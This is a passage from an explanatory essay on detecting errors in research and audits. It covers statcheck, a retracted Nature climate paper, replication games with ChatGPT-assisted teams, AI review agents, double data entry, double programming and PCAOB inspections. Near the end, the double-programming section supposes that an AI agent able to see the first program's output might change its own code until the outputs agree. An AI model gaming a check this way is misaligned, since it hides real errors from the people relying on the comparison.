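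The 49.6% figure therefore probably overstates the share of articles with real mistakes among the results statcheck read. The 12.9% figure is more reliable, because in the hand-checked sample, 1.0% of the results statcheck read had a mismatch that changed significance, compared with 0.9% by hand. Corrections raise p-values, so they can make a significant result look non-significant, but most of these mismatches were in the opposite direction. One-sided tests could explain some of those if the article never used any of the words statcheck searches for.

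Statcheck can also wrongly flag a one-sided test when the result is in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected, according to the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*. The correct p-value in that case is one minus half the two-sided value.

In 2017 the developers replied to the criticism with *The validity of the tool statcheck*. They found that the program flagged 85.3% to 100% of real mismatches and correctly passed 96.0% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions. Its overall accuracy was 96.2% to 99.9%.

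Even a highly accurate program can raise many false alarms when most results are correct. Suppose 43 of 1,000 results are wrong, as in the hand-checked sample. If statcheck flags all 43 and correctly passes 96.0% of the other 957, it also raises about 38 false alarms. Its overall accuracy is then 96.2%, but nearly half of its flags are wrong. If its accuracy were at the top of the developers' range, there would be almost no false alarms. Users should therefore check each flagged result before concluding that it is wrong.

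The accuracy figures also apply only to results that statcheck can read, which its website estimates at about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) reports that Schmidt recalculated the detection rate from the developers' own data and got 52%. An author deciding whether to trust a clean report needs this lower figure. It may differ from the developers' 85.3% or more because it includes errors in results that statcheck can't read. If the program reads 60% of results and flags 85.3% of the errors in those, it finds 51% of all errors.

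Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short lines of text with made-up results. The program missed results with a semicolon in place of a comma, with square brackets instead of round ones, or with another number between the test statistic and the p-value. It also skipped a line with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both impossible. In other lines it mistook unrelated statistics for a chi-square test and reported errors that did not exist. Böschen, who developed a competing program, chose the lines to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often each problem occurs in real articles. But he is right that a tool for catching typing errors is much less useful if a typing error can stop it from reading the result.

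### Journals that run statcheck during review

PsychOpen, a European publisher of open-access psychology journals, has run statcheck on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any mismatches before publication (PsychOpen, 2017).

Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two journals that had added statcheck to peer review with two similar psychology journals that had not. They examined more than 7,000 articles, with over 147,000 test results, from before and after the change. Both kinds of mismatch declined considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

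The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, and editors who chose to use it may also have made other changes that reduced errors. One of the two adopters, *Psychological Science*, had already begun awarding badges to articles with public data. The comparison with similar journals rules out trends that affected the whole field, but not changes specific to the adopters. With only two journals in each group, one unusual journal could also strongly influence the result. A stronger test would randomly assign manuscripts at the same journal to be checked by statcheck or not.

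The researchers also measured the error rate with statcheck, the same program the journals were using. An author can clear a statcheck flag by correcting the original mistake, but also by changing the p-value to match a mistyped test statistic or by rewriting the result in a format the program can't read. All three would lower the measured rate, but only the first would make the article more accurate. Nuijten, who helped develop statcheck, and Wicherts call their findings preliminary support for using it.

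### What the mismatches imply about reviewers

Reviewers can find these errors without the data or code, and their presence in print means that peer review did not filter them out, as Nuijten points out in LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). But the surviving errors alone don't show what share reviewers caught. If reviewers caught 10% of the mismatches and the authors corrected them, 10.8% of p-values would have been wrong at submission to leave 9.7% wrong in print. If reviewers caught half, 19.4% would have been wrong at submission. Authors may also have introduced some of the errors while revising their articles after review.

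Comparing submitted manuscripts with the published versions would help show which errors reviewers catch, but journals seldom release the originals. In *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?*, a study of 27,467 submissions to four journals, Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues (2022) note that little is known about how manuscripts change during review.

Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers remove few of the mismatches. The readers who missed 95% of the contradictions in a clinical trial report only had to compare statements printed in it. Seeing that "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05" is wrong is harder, because it takes a calculator or a good memory for statistical tables. If statcheck caused the steeper decline at the journals that adopted it, ordinary review there had been leaving in many mismatches that authors could correct once alerted.

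Etemady and Roettger suggest that if so many visible errors remain in published articles, there may be many more in the analyses themselves. That is possible, but mismatch rates can't settle the question. Researchers who make typing errors may still write their analysis code carefully, and a p-value will match its test statistic even if faulty code produced both.

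## Coding and data errors found in published analyses after peer review

Statcheck only compares the numbers reported in an article with each other. An error in the data or code usually leaves those numbers consistent, so someone has to open the files to find it. Researchers have done this for individual papers, for a large batch of articles and, in 2024, in a randomised experiment with teams of reviewers.

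### A climate estimate that depended on Uzbekistan

On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They measured how past temperature and rainfall affected economic growth in regions within countries, then projected the effects of future warming. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, the paper projected that the world economy would be 19% smaller by 2050 than it would have been without climate change, and about 62% smaller by 2100 if emissions were high. These losses were about three times as large as earlier estimates. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum for central banks and financial supervisors, used the paper to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics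 isn't broken*.

In the review file that *Nature* published, one reviewer called the paper "well explained and fairly convincing" but had "a hard time in believing the results" because the losses seemed too large. The reviewer approved the paper after some discussion with the authors. The debt paper and the JPMorgan risk model passed partly because their results looked plausible, but this paper passed even though an expert thought the result looked wrong and had no proof.

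In the data, Uzbekistan's economy appeared to shrink by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions appeared to grow by more than 90% in 2010. But World Bank figures put the country's annual growth over the past 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. Anyone who sorted the file by growth rate would have seen the faulty Uzbek rows near one end of the list.

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the problem by rerunning the analysis with one country left out at a time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100. Leaving out any other country changed the projections only slightly.

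A standard regression minimises the sum of squared errors, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. If growth is usually five percentage points away from the fitted value, one observation that is 90 points away adds as much to that sum as 324 ordinary ones. This is how a small country could matter so much in such a large dataset, which Hsiang said was not intuitive.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error in Uzbekistan's data to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. The mismatch between the two sources explains the apparent collapse in 2000 but not the growth in 2010.

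### How the authors and the journal responded

Kotz and his co-authors corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates calculated by comparing figures from two sources, and added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate. Their estimate for mid-century fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method to get the answer they wanted.

The authors corrected the data and added a control at the same time, so the drop of 1.4 points combines the effects of both changes. The exchange-rate conversion was clearly an error. The control may be a defensible choice, but the authors added it after learning how much their result depended on faulty data. To separate the two effects, they would need to report the estimate with only the data corrected.

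The critics said they had not systematically assessed the quality of the rest of the data, according to *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* in Il Bo Live, the University of Padua's magazine. Their check, which left out one country at a time, could also reveal an error only if that country changed the result on its own.

In a second critique, published in *Matters Arising*, Schötz (2025) argued that the paper understated the uncertainty of its estimate by treating regions as more independent than they were. Suppose 100 regions fall into ten groups, and the economies within each group always move together. There are then only ten independent observations, and a standard error calculated as if there were 100 is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Schötz concluded that the paper's results were not statistically significant after properly correcting for this dependence.

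The authors accepted part of this criticism and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres. Their likely range for mid-century losses widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations faded with distance. The new range excludes zero, but this does not settle the dispute, because "likely" in climate science conventionally means a probability of at least 66%, and a 95% interval could still include zero.

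*Nature* had already corrected the article in July 2024, because some rows of data appeared as decimals instead of percentages, but did not fix the Uzbek error. The two critiques appeared in August 2025, almost 16 months after the paper, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December. The retraction notice described the changes as "too substantial for a correction". By then, according to Retraction Watch, other papers had cited it 168 times. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) said that the authors planned to resubmit a revised version and still believed the damage from climate change would cost more than ambitious efforts to limit it.

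### A reversed sign in protein structures

A coding error led Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, to retract five papers, the earliest from 2001. His group worked out the shapes of proteins from the way their crystals scatter X-rays. An in-house program swapped two columns of measurements, which reversed the sign of the differences between them and inverted the resulting structures.

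The error came to light in 2006, when researchers in Switzerland published the structure of a related protein, which did not fit Chang's. As with the debt paper, somebody checked the program only after an outside result conflicted with the published one. A reviewer who read only the manuscripts could not have seen the swapped columns.

Rerunning the program on the same measurements would have produced the same inverted structures. *Computational reproduction*, which means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the published numbers, can therefore succeed when the analysis is wrong. It would also have succeeded for the climate paper if the code and data were complete. It catches missing files, code that no longer runs and numbers copied incorrectly, but to find other errors a person has to read the code and examine the data.

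### How often checkers find coding errors

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published social science, checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024, *Mass reproducibility and replicability*). Over 85% were fully computationally reproducible. About 25% contained coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages or wrong file paths.

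The 25% excludes any errors the checkers missed, and it may not apply to other journals or to papers whose authors do not share their files.

The project also ran 5,511 re-analyses that changed part of the original method, such as the sample or the definition of the outcome. About 70% of them supported the original result. Many of the re-analyses replaced one defensible choice with another, so the other 30% do not necessarily reflect coding errors.

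### Replication games with and without ChatGPT

To estimate how many coding errors such checkers miss, researchers need papers with known errors. The institute's "replication games" provided some. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, in 103 teams. At each of seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the organisers used two published papers in which they had found, but not disclosed, coding errors.

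These errors are more realistic than planted ones because the original authors made them and they remained after peer review. Some were made while preparing the data, such as combining two datasets incorrectly. Others were in the analysis, such as code that used different control variables from those the article described.

The organisers randomly assigned teams to three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT, without reading the article, data or code themselves. The organisers trusted them to follow this rule. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the paper's conclusions.

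An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested. The table gives the main results, with times only for the teams that succeeded.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
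| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Brodeur and colleagues also report that the average team missed 84.6% of the known errors. After adjusting for differences between teams, they estimate that AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and that AI-led teams missed 15 points more than human-only teams. These estimates imply that human-only teams caught roughly 22% of the errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%.

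Even the human-only rate is below the 29% to 33% for reviewers in the BMJ trial, who saw only manuscripts. This does not mean that access to code makes reviewers worse, because the original authors and referees had already missed the errors in the games, while the BMJ's researchers had planted theirs. The teams also had two other tasks and no reward for finding more errors. If three independent teams each found 22% of the known errors, together they would find at most about 53%.

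The results also show that reproducing a paper's numbers is weak evidence that its analysis is correct. Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers, usually with hours to spare, but they missed most of the known errors in the same papers.

Teams found an average of 1.90 real errors and raised an average of 0.68 false alarms. If the two counts do not overlap, about a quarter of the errors they reported were false alarms. There was no clear evidence that teams using ChatGPT raised more false alarms. The main weakness of the AI-led teams was that many found no errors.

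### Why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, which is surprising because they were free to ignore ChatGPT. They may have relied on its suggestions instead of reading the code closely, or felt less responsible for the result. Human-only teams may also have tried harder because they wanted to show what people could do. In focus groups held the following year, AI-assisted participants said they gave ChatGPT small tasks, such as finding files, and still needed their own expertise to catch subtle errors. They already knew the main results, which may have influenced their answers.

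Much of the gap came from human-only teams using Stata, a statistics program widely used in economics. They found more major errors than any other group. ChatGPT could run Python but not Stata, though this alone can't explain why people with access to ChatGPT did worse than people without it.

The error counts also depended on how the researchers scored the teams' reports. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), covers the same 103 teams and reports an average of 1.36 major errors found by human-only teams and 0.63 by AI-assisted teams. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors in both versions. They also found more minor errors in the earlier version (1.42 to 0.94), but AI-assisted teams found more in the later one (1.40 to 1.00).

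The two versions also report opposite results on heavy use of ChatGPT. In the earlier one, AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found fewer errors, which suggested that they relied on it too much, whereas in the later one they found more. The researchers did not assign the number of prompts at random, and the groups were small, so neither result is good evidence about over-reliance.

The AI-led results apply to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the main models available to the teams in 2024. Some AI-led teams struggled when ChatGPT followed invented reasoning or lost track of long material. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% reproduction rate a lower bound on what AI could do. They note that checking by hand costs about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, so even a system that reproduces a minority of papers could be useful where nobody would otherwise check them.

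### AI agents that read and run the code

A newer study, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which were language models that could search a project's files and run its code. It used 72 projects from a University of Michigan graduate course on time series, or data recorded over time. Most of the projects' models linked something hidden, such as the number of people infected with a disease, to imperfect data, such as reported cases.

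About five classmates had reviewed each project, with access to the report and its code. The instructor evaluated their reviews, added his own feedback and combined everything into one review. In April and May 2026, the researchers gave the same projects to four agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One agent had no special instructions, and the other three had checklists or extra steps. Each agent could make at most 15 criticisms per project.

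The agents raised between 32% and 36% of the issues in the human reviews. The human reviews were not complete lists of errors, so these percentages are not detection rates. The agent without special instructions made an average of 12.4 criticisms per project that no human reviewer had made, and some of them were serious.

In one epidemic model, for example, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents found the error, which the human reviewers had all missed. In another project, students added immigration to a disease model but never rebuilt the model with the new code, so their results "with immigration" almost certainly came from the old version. Only the agent without special instructions noticed, and the researchers confirmed the error by reading the code. As in Chang's program, the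 code in both projects could run without any warning.

Lee and colleagues examined only some criticisms like these in detail, so the agents' false alarm rate is unknown. Some of the agents' advice was wrong. One agent found the immunity error but proposed a correction that introduced another error. All four also exaggerated a problem with a set of confidence intervals, although they were right that the students had misdescribed the method.

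The human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four agents missed. Lee and colleagues had Claude sort them into five themes.

| Theme | Issues missed by all four agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | 29% |
| Statistical and scientific interpretation | 77 | 28% |
| Presentation and graphs | 60 | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 40 | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | 6% |

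Many of these, such as a missing figure caption or a suggestion for a better model, are not errors. Most of the clear errors are probably in the interpretation group. One report attributed a flat curve to a failure of the fitting procedure, but the data more likely contained too little information to estimate the quantity.

Adding more agents of this kind would probably not have helped much. Each agent missed between 379 and 397 of the human reviewers' issues, and about 70% of the issues one agent missed were also missed by all three others. If each agent had independently missed two thirds of the issues, that share would have been about 30%. All four agents used the same model, and their different instructions affected which extra problems they raised more than how many of the human reviewers' issues they found.

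The agents and the human reviewers may have found more of the same problems than these figures show. Other AI agents decided which criticisms matched. The researchers checked a sample of the matches and judged only 7.4% incorrect, but they do not report checking the criticisms left unmatched. In one project, the students had confused the number of people currently infected with the number of new cases. All four reviewing agents identified the confusion, while a human reviewer suspected only that the model handled random variation badly. The matching agents counted these as separate issues, although the second resulted from the first. Similarly, *Nature*'s reviewer noticed that the losses in the climate paper looked too large but did not find the Uzbek data that caused them.

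## Double data entry and double programming

The teams in the replication games had the code and still missed most of the known errors. Another way to check an analysis is to repeat part of it and have a computer compare the two results. In *double data entry*, people type up the same paper forms twice, and software lists every field where the two versions differ. In *double programming*, two programmers independently write code for the same output and compare the results.

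Comparing two versions of the data catches slips without relying on anyone to notice them. Someone who checks typed data against a form may see 5,372 and read it as the 5,327 on the page. If a second typist enters 5,327, the software will always flag the difference. A slip survives only if both versions contain it. Suppose each typist gets three fields in 1,000 wrong, at random. Both will get the same field wrong about nine times in a million, and will type the same wrong value even less often.

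Comparing the two entries can't catch an error that appears in both. If a nurse wrote the wrong weight on the form, two careful typists will both copy it. They may also both read an untidy 7 as a 1.

### Entering data twice

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods and trained them in it. The students then entered 30 data sheets, each with six types of data. One group entered everything once, another checked its entries by eye, and the third entered everything twice. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than entering the data once.

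To convert that ratio into errors per thousand entries, we need to know how many errors remain after double entry. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) used 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. On 4,776 tick-box questions, single entry produced eight errors and double entry produced one. The meta-analysis *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pools results from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

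| Errors per 1,000 entries | Single entry | Double entry | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulsen and colleagues, tick-box questions | 1.7 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Garza and colleagues, pooled clinical studies | 2.9 | 1.4 | 52% |

If double entry left 0.2 errors per 1,000 entries in Barchard and Pace's experiment, visual checking left about 6. If double entry left 1.4, visual checking left about 43. The rate of 43 seems high for simple copying, but a few of the pooled studies reported similar rates for single entry.

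The two studies in the table disagree about how much double entry helps, and neither gives a precise estimate. Paulsen and colleagues' Danish figure for double entry rests on one error. They also consulted the original forms only when single entry, double entry and an automatic scanner disagreed, so they would have missed any error that all three shared. Few of the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled were controlled comparisons, and different ways of counting can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Barchard and Pace's randomised experiment is better evidence that double entry itself reduces errors, but trained professionals might gain less from double entry than students do.

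Even 0.2 errors per 1,000 is far more than two typists would leave if both happened to make the same slip. A second experiment found one reason for the extra errors. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors while entering 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. The students used double entry, visual checking, reading aloud with a partner or reading aloud alone. Double entry was again by far the most accurate method. Whenever students using it made errors, they had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by adding a new error.

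The comparison therefore detected the mismatch, but some students then resolved it wrongly. Barchard and colleagues suggest telling people to make the entries match the original sheet, and perhaps having someone new resolve the mismatches. Many clinical studies already have a third person settle disagreements between the two typists.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), a poster on the same four methods, reports that double entry took 45% longer than visual checking and 60% longer than reading aloud with a partner. If visual checking takes an hour, double entry takes 87 minutes and reading with a partner takes 54. But partner reading occupies two people, so it uses about 109 minutes of work in total. Partner reading also left almost five times as many errors as double entry. For people who can't use double entry, Barchard and colleagues recommend visual checking or reading aloud alone.

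### When single entry is good enough

In a survey where 200 people answer 20 questions each, using double entry instead of single entry would prevent about six errors among the 4,000 entries. At the pooled clinical rates, the number of errors would fall from about 12 to about six, and at the Danish rates, from about seven to about one.

Six errors may not matter, depending on what they are. Suppose 100 people give ratings from 1 to 7, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Typing one 4 as a 2 lowers the average to 3.98. Typing it as 44 raises the average to 4.4 and the standard deviation to about 4, which could easily make a real difference between two groups look like chance. A program that rejects ratings above 7 would catch the second error with almost no effort, but it would miss the first.

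Small data entry errors can still distort results. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, 66% of the students who checked entries by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. Some of their values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Double entry reduced errors but had a limited effect on the estimated infection rates and on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy. Errors were rarest in Brazil, where some of the worms were uncommon, so most of the counts to be typed were zero.

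Double entry also does little if most errors arise earlier. Garza and colleagues report a pooled error rate of 66 per 1,000 for data that staff had extracted from medical records. Typing the data twice would prevent about 1.5 errors per 1,000, or roughly 2% of the total. To catch most of the rest, a second person would have to go back to the medical records. Questionnaires that patients answer online don't need double entry, because nobody types the answers from paper. Tick-box forms don't need it either if a scanner can read them, since scanning and double entry each produced one error in the Danish study.

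*A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes entering everything once and verifying a sample, which takes less work. If a checker looks at 1,000 randomly chosen entries and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below three per 1,000. Showing that it is below 0.3 per 1,000 would take about 10,000 entries. Both calculations assume that the checker never misses an error. Sampling can show that the data are good enough, but it doesn't correct errors outside the sample.

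Trial organisers can also use their own error records to decide whether to keep double entry. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines in which two people independently entered the core data. After 12 months the organisers reviewed whether to continue, since the errors had been very minor. They found that error rates took six or seven months to settle and were high on some forms, including the one for serious adverse events, and decided to keep double entry. A trial that stopped checking such forms because its overall error rate was low could lose some of its most important safety data.

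### Double programming in clinical trials

Once a trial's data are in the computer, programmers write code to turn them into the tables and figures that a regulator will read. Double programming usually works as follows:

1. A statistician writes a specification that defines every variable and lays out every table.
2. A production programmer writes the program whose output will go into the trial report.
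3. A second programmer writes a separate program from the same specification, without looking at the first one.
4. Software compares the two outputs value by value and lists the differences.
5. The programmers find the cause of each difference, correct the program or the specification, and run the comparison again until the outputs match.

Suppose the specification defines the outcome as each patient's change in blood pressure from the last measurement before treatment. One patient's readings were 150 the week before treatment, 140 on the morning of the first dose and 130 at the end of the trial. If the morning reading has no recorded time, one programmer may count it as before treatment and calculate a fall of 10, while the other leaves it out and calculates a fall of 20. The comparison shows the difference, and the programmers ask the statistician which reading to use.

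If both programmers leave out the morning reading, their outputs match and nobody questions the omission. The outputs also match if the statistician wrote the wrong definition and both programmers followed it correctly. Double programming is therefore a strong check on whether a program does what a programmer thinks the specification means and a weaker check on whether the programmer has understood it, but it does not test whether the specification is right.

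Several errors described earlier show the same division. A second person who averaged the debt data for all 20 countries would have got a different average from the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. An independently written program would probably not have swapped the same two columns as Chang's. But two programs that read the same faulty growth figures for Uzbekistan would have produced matching results.

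The second programmer must be a different person, because someone who has misunderstood a specification will probably misunderstand it again. This seems to matter less for data entry, since someone who types a number twice will rarely make the same slip both times. The report on the worm trials cites evidence that double entry is better than the alternatives whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each.

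Double programming is an industry custom. The international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, ICH E9, calls for reliable software and documented testing, but not for a second program. The 2025 revision of the guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), calls for sponsors to document the quality control of their statistical programming but lets them choose the method. Companies often reserve full double programming for a trial's most important results and have a colleague read the code for the rest.

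Regulators are also somewhat flexible about double data entry. According to Trial Forge, a project that aims to make trials more efficient, Tayside Clinical Trials Unit in Scotland uses an alternative that has passed inspection by the UK drug regulator. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues (2011) argued in *Improving the quality of drug research or simply increasing its cost* that no study had yet shown the rules on managing trial data to be effective.

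There is little good data on how many errors double programming catches. Companies record the differences they find but rarely publish the records, which also omit errors that both programmers made. To measure a detection rate, researchers need programs that different people wrote from the same specification, and a reliable way to know the right answers.

### How often independent programs fail together

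Software engineers ran that experiment in the 1980s for a different purpose. In *N-version programming*, a system runs several programs written from the same specification and uses the answer that most of them give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

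The researchers asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted, and then went through a million more. The correct answers came from another program that had already gone through several million tests.

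Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The table compares the observed counts with those expected from each program's own failure rate.

| Programs failing on the same test | Expected in a million tests if independent | Observed |
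|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |

On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. All the faults that Knight and Leveson had by then found in more than one program involved programs from both universities, so the failures were not due to shared teaching at one university.

The value of double programming depends on how often a second program fails when the first one does. The published counts imply that an average program failed on 702 tests in a million, and that a randomly chosen pair failed together on 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as there would be if programs failed independently, but comparing the pair's outputs would still have exposed at least 98% of the first program's failures. The share could be higher, because two programs can both fail and still give different answers. One unusually bad program caused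 over half of all the failures, but without it the share is still at least 96%.

These percentages are averages, and some pairs would have done much worse. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those tests as well. Comparing these two programs could have exposed the first program's failures only where the two wrong answers differed.

The percentages also count failed tests, but a trial's program runs on one set of data, so what matters in a trial is whether both programs contain the same fault. About half of the faults in the experiment affected two or more programs. For example, four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 0.5 degrees differ by less than 0.00004, so a program that rounds its numbers may treat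 the two angles as equal. If one of these four programmers had been paired at random with another from the group, the chance that both had made this mistake would have been 3 in 26, or 12%.

Another common fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

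Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the common faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed most of its problems. They suggested that some parts of a task are harder for everyone, which is also why three reviewers find fewer errors than the independence formula predicts. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. A new trial's specification has probably had less testing than theirs, so two programmers may make more of the same errors.

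The experiment is a limited guide to clinical trials. It used one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, although the one with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same errors as others. Knight and Leveson stress that their result shows only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Researchers were still arguing about this when Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compared their own programs with those from a NASA project at four universities.

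One remedy is to duplicate the specification too. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which researchers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language and used mathematical methods to check that the two agreed before anyone wrote a program. Similarly, two statisticians on a trial could separately turn the protocol into definitions. This would catch many misreadings of the protocol, but not a mistake in the protocol itself.

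### An AI system as the second programmer

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, which stayed mostly within safety-critical work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, notes that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. The same reasoning applies to double programming, so an AI agent could write the second program for analyses that now get only a quick read or no check.

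There is not yet a good estimate of how many errors such a second program would expose. The number would depend on whether the AI makes the same mistakes as the first programmer. If one model writes both programs, the risk of shared mistakes is probably high, since the four reviewing agents built on the same model missed mostly the same issues in the student projects. If a person writes the first program, an AI might repeat fewer of that person's mistakes than a second person would, so comparing the two programs could expose more errors. Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with a mixture of human and AI programmers would test this.

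The AI's own errors also add to the cost, and a cheap second program can become expensive if people have to investigate many mismatches caused by the AI. Suppose a person has produced 100 tables, five of them wrong, and an AI gets 20 of its 100 versions wrong, independently of the person. On average, comparing the two sets will expose at least four of the person's five errors, but it will also flag 19 tables that the person got right. If the AI gets only two in 100 wrong, the comparison will expose almost all five errors and flag about two correct tables.

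The AI should write its program without access to the first program or its output, and a person should resolve each mismatch by checking the specification and the data. An agent that can see the first program's output could change its own code until the two outputs agree, much as some students in the data-entry experiment made their two versions match each other instead of the original sheet.

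## Audits of company accounts

Most of the reviewers in the experiments were students or volunteers, who lost nothing if they missed an error. Auditors of company accounts have stronger reasons to be careful. They earn fees and need a licence, investors can sue them, and in the United States a regulator inspects their audits. But the company whose accounts they check pays those fees, which gives them a reason to be less careful.

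Auditors test samples of transactions and concentrate on the parts of the accounts where errors are most likely or would matter most. They also set a materiality threshold, roughly the size at which an error could change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earns $100 million, an auditor may accept errors that add up to less than $5 million. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A favourable opinion offers "reasonable assurance", rather than a guarantee, that they contain no material misstatement. For example, if 1% of a company's invoices are wrong and the auditor tests 60 at random, there is a 55% chance that all 60 will be correct.

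There is no published detection rate for audits in general. The available figures measure how often auditors give an opinion without enough evidence, how often companies correct their accounts after publication, and how often auditors are the first to discover a fraud.

### Opinions without enough evidence

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), selects some of each audit firm's audits and examines parts of them. Part I.A of its inspection reports contains the most serious findings, those where the auditor did not have sufficient evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes, as one example, some audit teams that tested a company's revenue by looking for correlations in its data, noticed that some of the data was unrelated to revenue, and did not consider how this affected their test.

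The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and the six largest firms are those four plus BDO and Grant Thornton. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters) provides the figures for 2020 to 2022, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) provides those for 2025.

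| Year of inspection | Big Four | Six largest firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | – | – |
| 2021 | 16% | – | – |
| 2022 | 26% | – | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 39% (estimate) |
| 2025 | 8% | 13% (39 of 312 audits) | – |

Smaller firms do much worse. Among firms outside the global networks, the rate in 2024 was about 61% at those the PCAOB inspects only once every three years. Less frequent inspection may explain part of the gap, but the rate was still about 52% at those it inspects every year.

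The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk, so these percentages don't apply to audits in general. It also picks some at random, and in 2024 it expected Part I.A findings in 19% of those, compared with 37% of those chosen by risk. The 19% is a better guide to ordinary audits, at least at the larger firms, where it makes most of its random selections. But a year earlier the two rates were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, so they may miss failures in the rest.

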